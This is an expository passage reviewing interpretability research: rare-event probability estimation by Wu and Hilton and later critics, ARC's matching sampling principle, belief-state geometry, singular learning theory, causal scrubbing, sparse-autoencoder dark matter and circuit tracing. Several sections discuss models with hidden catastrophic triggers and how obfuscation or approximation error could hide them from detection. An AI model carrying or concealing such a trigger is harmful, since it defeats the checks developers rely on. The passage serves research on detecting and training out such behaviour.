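### Why searching won

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. It depends only on the ratio of p to q, whereas errors on the rarest tokens would barely affect an ordinary squared error. The loss is infinite when q is 0, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's estimates through a fitted formula that raised zero estimates above 0. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. "Constant" means using the same best-fitting estimate for every token, which is about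 all that random sampling could achieve with this budget.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the one-layer model on Spanish. Wu and Hilton think MHIS did better on the larger models because tokens interact more in them. Even the best method was not very accurate. By a second measure, squared error on a logarithmic scale, MHIS was typically off by a factor of about 5 on the four-layer model, compared with 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant.

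The search methods won partly because, in these models, following gradients usually led to inputs that produced the target. QLD was limited by its assumption that a and b are independent. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its loss fell but levelled off above that of the search methods. More samples would have corrected an uneven split between a and b, so the remaining error must come from a dependence between them that the method ignores, which can exist even though they are uncorrelated. QLD is also a weak test of ARC's approach because it uses only the last layer of activations. Hilton said that the methods ARC hoped to develop would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

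Searching fails in some cases that are easy to construct. SHA-256 scrambles any input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a particular result. But we can estimate the probability of that result as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. In *ARC progress update*, the forum version of *Competing with sampling*, Eric Neyman describes a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. ARC would like to be able to train out this behaviour without factoring the number.

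Searching for inputs also offers nothing new for training, since adding the inputs it finds to the training data is standard adversarial training. An estimate based on activations could give developers something else to minimise, which was Wu and Hilton's main reason for staying interested in that approach even though it performed worse.

The ranking of the methods depends on how they are scored. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the formula for raising estimates of zero was fitted using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. They reran the comparison on the same models and distributions with a loss that stays finite at zero, and found that the search methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. They also added their own method, which starts from typical activations, keeps those closest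 to producing the target, generates variations on them, and repeats. If one in ten survives each round, nine rounds correspond to a probability of one in a billion.

With a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the others tested on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. For someone checking for catastrophes, overestimating may be the safer mistake. However, neither method explains the target's probability from the weights. Parulekar and Liu sample from a distribution fitted to observed activations, and traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in its tails.

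### Three one-in-a-million conditions

In 2025, ARC turned from language models to simpler networks that it could analyse mathematically. It also broadened its goal to estimating any average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

ARC illustrates the value of structure with a catastrophe detector that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If we can tell from the model, the detector and the input distribution that the conditions are independent, then the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Observing a catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes only around 3 million, a million per condition.

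These figures are only orders of magnitude. With a million samples for each condition, there is a 75% chance that at least one condition never appears, which would make the estimate zero. A hundred million samples for each would reduce the typical error to about 17%. That total of 300 million is still about 3 billion times fewer than the 10¹⁸ samples needed to observe the catastrophe directly.

The estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Three million samples would probably reveal a connection that strong, but probably not a weaker one that made all three coincide once in a billion inputs, even though the estimate would then be a billion times too low. The argument therefore needs to establish independence by understanding the computation, since failing to observe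 the conditions together is not enough.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that understanding of this kind is always available in some form. Let M be a network architecture and θ its weights. The network takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, each a string of bits, and outputs a number. The principle states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights θ there is some advice π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

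1. G runs in time O(1/ε²) × the time of one run of the network.
2. Its error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

The time limit is the time sampling would need for 1/ε² runs, and the right-hand side of the inequality is the mean squared error sampling would have after that many runs. The last condition, the only informal one, excludes sampling itself, which would otherwise satisfy the principle trivially.

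ARC added the context to prevent cheating. In its first version, the network had only the input x, so the advice could be the average output, and the estimator could repeat it. A 40-bit context gives about a trillion averages, one for each context. Advice for a network with a million weights has no room to list them, so it has to describe something about the network that helps with most contexts. The estimator only has to match sampling on average over contexts, because otherwise someone could choose the context on which it does worst.

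ARC believes the principle because a discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause, and advice can point to that cause. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument estimates its average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several gates reuse the same inputs, the advice can identify the resulting correlations and the estimator can correct for them without running the circuit.

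The circuit's output might instead depend only on the first 10 bits, and happen to be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then identifies those bits, and the estimator checks the combinations itself. If it has time for only 512 of them, it assumes that the rest average 0.5. Its typical error is then about 0.011, which is better than the 0.022 for 512 random samples, but not by much. Because of such cases, ARC aims only to match sampling in general. ARC expects a mechanistic estimator that can match sampling for all weights to do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure to exploit.

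The principle is very broad. Neyman considers the case where M is an interpreter that runs any program for up to a million steps, and θ is the program. One estimator would then have to work for every program, given the right advice. If such an estimator existed, the principle would also hold for every other architecture, because a program can describe any network.

### Finding the advice, and averaging over training runs

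A guarantee that good advice exists is of little use if nobody can find the advice, so ARC has another version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm turns the same seed into advice, taking at most a constant factor longer than training. The seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training data, so the explaining algorithm can follow training and record structure as it forms. The estimator must match sampling on average over seeds as well as contexts. If finding the advice took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC would consider well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

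ARC believes that following the training process is necessary because obfuscation can hide the structure of finished weights, as it did for the circuits in the backdoor game. A record of how the structure formed would avoid this problem.

The estimator does not need to be able to check the advice. Neyman imagines a training procedure that tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An explaining algorithm with access to the training process could report this but would have no short proof of it, so the estimator would have to accept the advice without checking it. Neyman thinks this is acceptable because the principle already guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. However, that guarantee implies little about any single run, and a developer usually wants to release one particular model.

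Another version has no advice and uses random weights, with the error averaged over many random networks. ARC made most of its later progress on this version, including some estimates of rare events that beat sampling.

### Why guessing zero does so well

Squared error is a poor measure of success for rare events, because an estimator that always returns zero scores very well. If an event has probability p, sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of about p/N, and always returning zero has an error of p². Returning zero therefore scores better whenever N is less than about 1/p. For a one-in-a-million event and a thousand runs, the error is 10⁻⁹ for sampling and 10⁻¹² for returning zero.

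The principle rules this out as a general strategy because the same estimator has to work for all weights, including those of networks in which the event is common, and has to match sampling at every tolerance. With a billion runs, sampling's error for the one-in-a-million event falls to 10⁻¹⁵, so an estimate of zero is no longer accurate enough.

But at practical budgets, the principle still allows a guess of zero. For the three-condition catastrophe, zero remains acceptable until the budget reaches about 10¹⁸ runs. The requirement is even weaker when the error is averaged over contexts. Suppose the event has a probability of 1/2 in one context out of a thousand and one in a million in all the others. Sampling's average error then comes almost entirely from the one context where the event is common. An estimator that was exactly right in that context could answer zero in all the others and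 still match sampling up to about 250 million runs.

So an estimator could satisfy the principle and still be useless for detecting rare catastrophes with any realistic amount of compute. ARC also expects a mechanistic estimator to far outperform sampling when a network has a lot of structure, as in the three-condition example. It is relying on that expectation, which the principle does not guarantee. A loss based on ratios, like the one Wu and Hilton used, would penalise an estimate of zero, but ARC did not build one into the principle.

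### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025 and contributed some of the theory behind Wu and Hilton's paper, has written a series of posts about the obstacles ARC faces. ARC has directed readers of its blog to these posts. By the time he left, Matolcsi was very sceptical of ARC's plans. He considers the 2024 experiments a negative result for ARC, since the method inspired by its ideas did worse than the baseline, though he doesn't think first experiments settle the matter.

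He also worries that approximation errors will obscure small probabilities. Suppose a hidden trigger gives a model a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe, and the approximations elsewhere in the estimate cause errors of about one in a billion. The estimate would look much the same with or without the trigger, and training the model to lower the estimate would mostly change the errors. Accidental catastrophes could also hide the trigger, because a distribution wide enough to include it will also include many nonsensical inputs, on which even a harmless model might occasionally do something that counts as a catastrophe.

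Wu and Hilton suggest defining a catastrophe so strictly that a model could not cause one by accident, but this would not help with approximation errors. Hilton's three-neuron example suggests a partial answer to those errors. An algorithm that finds the dangerous combination can calculate its contribution separately, so errors elsewhere do not hide it. This only works if the algorithm can identify which combination to look for. A member of ARC who replied to Matolcsi counted this among the objections that seemed most serious, and reported that Christiano still thought ARC could overcome all of them.

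Another difficulty is that low probability estimation requires a precisely specified input distribution, while real inputs come from the world. One could train a generative network to turn random numbers into realistic inputs, and use a second network to detect catastrophes. The probability of a catastrophe would then be a purely mathematical fact about known weights. But the generator would have learned from real data, so explaining its behaviour would raise the same problem. After discussing this with Matolcsi, the ARC member agreed that a fully formal version of low probability estimation was not an especially compelling application.

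ARC later answered that an estimator may learn about the world from samples, but not about the model, because training has optimised only the model to look good, not the world's data. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0, and the model misbehaves whenever the input exceeds 5. The true probability of misbehaviour is about one in 3.5 million. From 10,000 sample inputs, an estimator can learn the mean to within about 0.01 and then calculate the probability to within about 5%. Counting instances of misbehaviour would take about 1.3 billion inputs to reach the same accuracy.

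The calculation assumes that the inputs are Gaussian even five standard deviations from the mean, where 10,000 samples provide almost no evidence. Hilton's team had run into this problem in 2024, when they modelled logits as Gaussian and found that the tails did not fit. ARC acknowledged in 2026 that it had spent very little time on concrete problems with real data.

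## 2023–2026: Mathematical theories of representation and learning

ARC's estimates start from a network's weights. Two other mathematical programmes also make precise predictions about networks. Belief-state geometry starts from the process that generates the training data and predicts how a trained network's activations will be arranged. Singular learning theory starts from the loss and predicts which of several possible solutions learning will favour as the amount of data grows.

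### Tracking a hidden state

A hidden Markov process moves at random among states that an observer cannot see, and emits a token at each step. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next token of such processes. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9, or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

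Someone who knows these numbers but sees only the tokens can work out how likely each hidden state is. The resulting list of probabilities is called the belief state. Let η be the current belief state, written as a row, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and emits x. After the observer sees x, the new belief state is

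η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Starting from equal probabilities, an A gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the belief state becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If a second A follows instead, the first probability rises to 0.97.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it, and longer sequences produce triangles within those. The belief states for all possible sequences therefore form a fractal. According to computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of the limits of prediction, an optimal predictor must distinguish any two histories that imply different futures. Shai and colleagues therefore expected to find the fractal in the network's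 activations.

Their transformer had four layers and 64 activations at each position, and read sequences of up to 10 tokens. They ran it on all possible sequences, recorded the final layer's activations *a*, and used linear regression to fit

b ≈ W*a* + c,

where b is the correct belief state, W is a 3 × 64 matrix and c is a list of three constants. The fitted map turned the activations into a close copy of the predicted fractal. Its mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to an error of about 0.02 in the probabilities. A map fitted to only 20% of the data did about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

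In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so this result can't show whether the network represents anything more than its next prediction. A second process, RRXOR, repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that equals 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. The first bit doesn't affect the second but helps determine the third, so different belief states can give the same next-token probabilities. In the network trained on RRXOR, distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. No single layer contained the whole belief state, so the researchers had to combine the activations of all the layers to recover it.

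The theory determines the belief states, but it does not imply that a linear map can recover them. Shai and colleagues point to a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing belief states linearly. How a network computes its predictions can also depend on its design. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), transformers trained on random walks across a grid first computed the walker's position and the time, then used them to predict the next step. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a running state, predicted equally well but had no such separate stage.

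### From five hidden processes to ordinary text

The number of possible hidden states grows quickly when several processes run at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream, with one token for each of the 432 combinations of outputs. A belief state over all combinations of hidden states varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate belief states need only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the combined representation would have needed 135.

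They then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the probabilities for the five processes depend on one another, so keeping a separate belief state for each process loses information. Even so, the networks settled at about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps and added more only later. This resembles the presumption of independence, but as a tendency of training rather than a rule for making estimates.

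In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six existing, openly available language models. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. Thirty of the processes were new, so the models had to infer them from the sequence. Linear maps recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

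A high R² is limited evidence that a model represents belief states, because for most families of processes, linear maps also did surprisingly well when the model read independent random letters and the target was the belief state those letters would have implied. Balcells and colleagues therefore compared the fits with several controls and also changed the activations directly. When they replaced the activations with those for a different belief state, the model's predictions shifted to match it. Substituting a random belief state did not have this effect. However, a belief state includes the next-token probabilities, which alone might have caused the shift. Another limitation is that they chose processes that the models predicted well.

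The main doubt is whether any of this holds for natural text. The experiments in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) start from a process that the researchers specified, so they could compute its geometry exactly and check whether a network contained it. Nobody can specify the process that generates English, so researchers have tried two workarounds.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, planted a hidden variable in otherwise ordinary text by having a language model write while one of eight fixed patterns was added to its activations. The active pattern changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new transformer trained on this text represented the correct probabilities for the eight patterns with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a control network whose training text had the same patterns but switched among them in any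 order. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current pattern rather than from learning how the pattern moved. The ring did appear in the average activations for the eight patterns. The true ordering fitted best of 2,520 possible orderings, though the ring explained only 38% of the variation among the averages.

The other approach is to search an existing model without knowing the hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, for groups of features whose combined activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the position within this shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, on at least one of two sets of samples. None of three randomly assembled groups passed the test, but this is weak evidence, because all three would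 fail 23% of the time even if random groups passed as often as the candidates. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

### Free energy and the learning coefficient

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same outputs. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron with no bias and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

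The theory's central formula concerns a region W\* around a set of weights w\* where the loss is at a local minimum. For n training examples, the region's free energy is

Fₙ(W\*) = −log ∫ exp(−n · ℓₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where ℓₙ is the average loss on the examples, φ is a prior distribution over weights, and the integral covers the region. As n grows,

Fₙ(W\*) = n · ℓₙ(w\*) + λ(w\*) · log n − (m(w\*) − 1) · log log n + O(1).

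Here λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and the last term stays bounded. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every setting of the weights based on the prior and the data, and almost all of that probability falls in the region with the lowest free energy.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.51 and a learning coefficient of 20, and another has a loss of 0.50 and a learning coefficient of 30. Ignoring the smaller terms, the free energies at 1,000 examples are about 648 and 707, so the first region is favoured despite its higher loss. The free energies are equal at about 9,100 examples, and beyond that the second region is favoured. The formula therefore predicts abrupt switches from simple solutions to more complex and more accurate ones.

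The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold falls. When the multiplicity m is 1, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ for small ε. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples with two weights. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the coefficient is 1, so halving ε halves the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴, which is much flatter near its minimum, the coefficient is 1/4, so halving ε reduces the volume by only 16%.

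If the loss curves upwards in every direction, as in the first example, the coefficient λ is half the number of weights. Flat directions reduce it. Equivalently, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time ε halves. Flat directions are also why a network's allowance in surprise accounting can be smaller than its parameter count.

Computing the volume directly is infeasible for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient with a random walk. Starting from the trained weights, they repeatedly take a small step that lowers the loss on a batch of examples, add random noise, and pull the weights slightly back towards the starting point. The estimate is

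λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start).

With a million examples and an average increase in loss of 0.001, this gives about 72. Lau and colleagues found the method accurate for networks without nonlinear functions, for which the true value is known from theory.

### A stage of training that the coefficient marked

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

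| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads in the first layer increasingly attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two heads in the second layer complete an induction circuit |
| After 17,000 | None found |

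An induction circuit continues a repeated phrase. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "Potter". The circuit finished forming during the fourth stage, when the model also made more use of earlier text to improve its predictions.

Other training runs divided into similar stages. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in the model after drawing the boundaries between stages, and they did not show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model. The estimated coefficient also fell during the third stage, while the usual account of switches between solutions covers only rises. A fall at constant loss would lower the free energy, but they left a full explanation of such stages as an open problem.

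Later work has refined the measurements. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduced versions of the local learning coefficient for individual parts of a network, to track how attention heads take on different roles. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) applied the coefficient to networks that sort lists. It explains that researchers must tune how strongly the random walk is pulled back towards the trained weights, so that it covers the region around them without reaching neighbouring minima. This choice affects every estimate. Exact values remain hard to derive even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier formula sometimes gives results far from the known values, because it does not cover the most irregular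 points of the loss.

The main doubt about singular learning theory is whether it applies to ordinary training. Watanabe's formula describes Bayesian inference as the number of examples grows, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through the weights. Hoogland and colleagues cite an experiment on small networks in which both processes went through sudden transitions that showed up in the estimated coefficient, but they acknowledge that the general connection between the two is not understood.

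### Averaging over weights and averaging over inputs

Belief-state geometry makes the same prediction for every network that predicts a given process well, and finding out whether a particular network predicts well requires running it. The linear map also comes from observed activations, which makes it inductive in ARC's terms. A heuristic explanation of the Mess3 network would instead need an argument, based on the weights, that the layers update the belief state correctly, and would have to derive the network's average loss from that. The linear map might be useful as advice for such an argument. In 2024, Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks contained a circuit that performs the update. Piotrowski and colleagues have since proposed and tested a mechanism in attention layers, but research on this question is at an early stage.

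The learning coefficient depends on a network's trained weights, but it does not determine the network's outputs. If we swap the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout a training set, and swap the corresponding output weights of a trained network, the loss and the learning coefficient stay the same. But the network now outputs "dog" wherever it used to output "cat", and vice versa.

Free energy averages over many settings of the weights with the data fixed, whereas a heuristic explanation averages over inputs with the weights fixed. The theory of wide networks, which have very many neurons in each layer, also averages over weights. In its basic form, it describes how the output for a fixed input varies among networks with random weights.

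A network with one input x and N ReLU neurons shows the difference. Let its output be

f(x) = (1/√N) · Σᵢ vᵢ ReLU(wᵢx),

with every vᵢ and wᵢ drawn from a standard Gaussian. For x = 1, the outputs of different random networks have mean 0 and variance 1/2, and their distribution approaches a Gaussian as N grows. This describes the whole collection of networks but leaves open what any one of them does. For a single network with standard Gaussian inputs, the one-neuron integral gives a mean output of

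0.399 · (1/√N) · Σᵢ vᵢ|wᵢ|.

This number varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.399, however large N is. For someone who knows only that the weights are random, the best guess is 0, which is typically wrong by about 0.4. The number can be calculated exactly here from the actual weights. ARC's 2026 work on random networks also uses each network's own weights to estimate its mean output.

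## 2022–2026: What empirical interpretability leaves unexplained

Researchers have applied empirical interpretability to commercial language models, but each resulting explanation covers only part of what a model does. Since 2022, researchers have tried to measure how much these explanations leave out.

### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things rather than to one feature, such as "this text mentions Texas". The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations.

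For example, two activations can represent three features whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). Taking the dot product with each direction gives 2, −1 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths.

This works only when few features are active at once. If the first two features both have strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation gives strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Rebuilding the activations from these strengths gives (0.25, 0.43), only half of the original.

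A sparse autoencoder does a similar calculation with directions that it learns from data. It is a separately trained network that converts activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths h, then tries to rebuild x from them:

h = σ(W₁(x − b)), SAE(x) = W₂h + b.

The function σ sets most strengths to zero, and each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. Training reduces the squared size of the error, x − SAE(x), while keeping the number of active features small. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is active.

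A circuit, whether it consists of neurons, attention heads or features, can reproduce a model's answers and still be incomplete. Suppose a model has two components that can each do the task alone, and the proposed circuit includes only one of them. The circuit and the model both answer every question correctly. But if we remove the component they share, the circuit fails completely while the model still answers every question correctly.

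The post *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a completeness test based on this idea, which it takes from Wang and colleagues. Let F measure performance, M be the model and C the circuit. For every set K of components in the circuit, the test compares the two after removing K:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

The difference should be small for every set K. A circuit with 20 components has about a million such sets, so checking them all becomes impractical as circuits grow. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves a model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. The paper applies these tests to six circuits from earlier research.

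The result of such a test also depends on how the component is removed. If a component outputs 5 on every input in the dataset, its output carries no information about which input the model received. Setting that output to zero may still wreck the model's performance, because later layers rely on the constant. Replacing it with the component's output on another input from the dataset changes nothing, because that output is also 5.

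### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a test that scores a whole explanation with a single number. The test applies to average behaviour, such as a model's low loss on a dataset. The explanation is stated as a hypothesis, which consists of a diagram of the network's calculation, a simpler diagram of what the calculation represents, and a list of which parts of the two diagrams correspond.

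Suppose a network takes three numbers and computes whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D combines the two. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another component, C, play no role.

Suppose we run the network on (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is right, we can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. We cannot take B's activation from that input, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

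Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements at once. It works backwards from the output, and for each component it randomly picks another input on which that component should represent the same thing. It then compares the average loss of this scrubbed network with the original loss:

share of loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original).

L_shuffled is the loss when the network's outputs are randomly paired with the wrong labels. If shuffling raises the loss from 0.1 to 2.1 and scrubbing raises it to 0.6, the hypothesis recovers (2.1 − 0.6)/(2.1 − 0.1) = 75%.

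Causal scrubbing's replacements remove all connections between activations that are not part of the hypothesis, which is close to ARC's presumption of independence. Redwood Research says ARC's work on heuristic explanations strongly influenced it, and describes interpretability hypotheses as defeasible in the same sense as heuristic explanations. But causal scrubbing measures the resulting loss by running the network on samples, rather than deriving the network's performance from its weights.

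### What the scores showed

Redwood Research first tested a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The main claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds. The third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The string "())(" passes the check made by the first two heads but fails the third head's check.

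Further claims specified how these heads get their information. The main claim recovered 88% of the loss when combined with an account of the first two heads, and 84% with an account of the third. With both accounts it recovered only 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so can be wrong in more ways.

The second test concerned induction, the continuation of repeated phrases, in a two-layer attention-only model. In the standard account, a first-layer head records which token came before each position, and a second-layer head uses this to find an earlier copy of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next. On text where induction should often help, this hypothesis recovered 35% of the loss.

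Redwood Research then revised the hypothesis to let the second-layer head compare runs of three tokens instead of single tokens, and use more of the first layer's output at the current position. They also added a separate description of three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%, so the well-known account had left out most of what made these heads useful.

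It is hard to say how good 86% is. A few months later, one of the researchers wrote in a comment on the post that they did not really know what the numbers meant. An explanation that scored 95% would have felt basically correct, but those with lower scores might be good enough for some purposes or too incomplete to be useful.

A high score can also be misleading. The hypothesis that every detail of the network matters allows no real replacements, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. Surprise accounting avoids this by also counting the surprise of the explanation itself.

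A more specific hypothesis can score too well if it omits a harmful correlation. Suppose two components each add an error with variance 1, and the errors are always equal, so their sum has variance 4. If scrubbing takes the two errors from different inputs, they become independent and their sum has variance 2, so the scrubbed network may perform better than it should. A hypothesis may also omit a circuit that suppresses a useful rule of thumb. If that circuit only does harm on the test data, omitting it makes the rule seem to explain more of the performance than it does. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary make a hypothesis more specific wherever that would change the score most, which would expose such omissions.

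### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

Larger autoencoders learn more features, but earlier measurements suggested that their error would level off above zero however large they became. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remaining error, which they call dark matter. They used existing autoencoders for open language models, namely the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each and excluded the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier for autoencoders to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 sets of activations.

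They first asked whether a linear function of the original activations could predict the error. They fitted the function on 150,000 sets of activations and tested it on the rest. It predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder and the layer. The error's size alone was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of the variance explained.

If an autoencoder has not yet learned some features, its error should be partly linearly predictable. If a model has 100 features with nearly perpendicular directions and the autoencoder has learned 60, the other 40 end up in the error, and a linear function can pick out their directions. A larger autoencoder might learn those features.

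In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the rest of the error, which no linear function predicted, stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew with the number of active features held fixed. In some other layers it fell somewhat. Engels and colleagues suggest that this error may consist of nonlinear combinations of features, which larger autoencoders might never learn.

They tested this by training a new autoencoder on each part of one autoencoder's error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable by an automated test. These modest differences fit the idea that the two parts differ in kind, but they don't establish what the nonlinear part contains.

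Both parts affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced real activations with reconstructed ones, the loss rose, and adding back either part reduced this increase roughly in proportion to the part's size. A better method of choosing feature strengths for each input cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Predicting the error does not explain it either. The linear function takes the original activations as input, so its success shows that they contain the missing information but does not identify what that information represents.

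### One prompt in four

An autoencoder identifies features at one place in a network, but an explanation of an output also has to show how features affect each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by replacing the MLP layers of a language model with a trained substitute made of features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph showing how strongly each active feature influences other features and the output.

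Ameisen and colleagues measured how often substitute models gave the same top prediction as the original 18-layer model. They used only cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes easy tokens. The largest substitute agreed with the original in 50% of these cases.

To study a particular prompt, researchers add a correction at each layer so that the substitute matches the model exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no interpretation. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moves between positions but not why. In the graph for a prompt about an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the letters of "DAG" traced back to the last three words, but "National" had little influence. The researchers suspected that this word mainly affected attention, where their method could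 not detect its effect.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a substitute with 30 million features. In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California, its output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model did not rely only on the two-step reasoning.

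Lindsey and colleagues gave a rough, subjective estimate that the graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in these they report finding only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate dates from March 2025 and concerns a model released in October 2024, so it describes an early stage of these tools.

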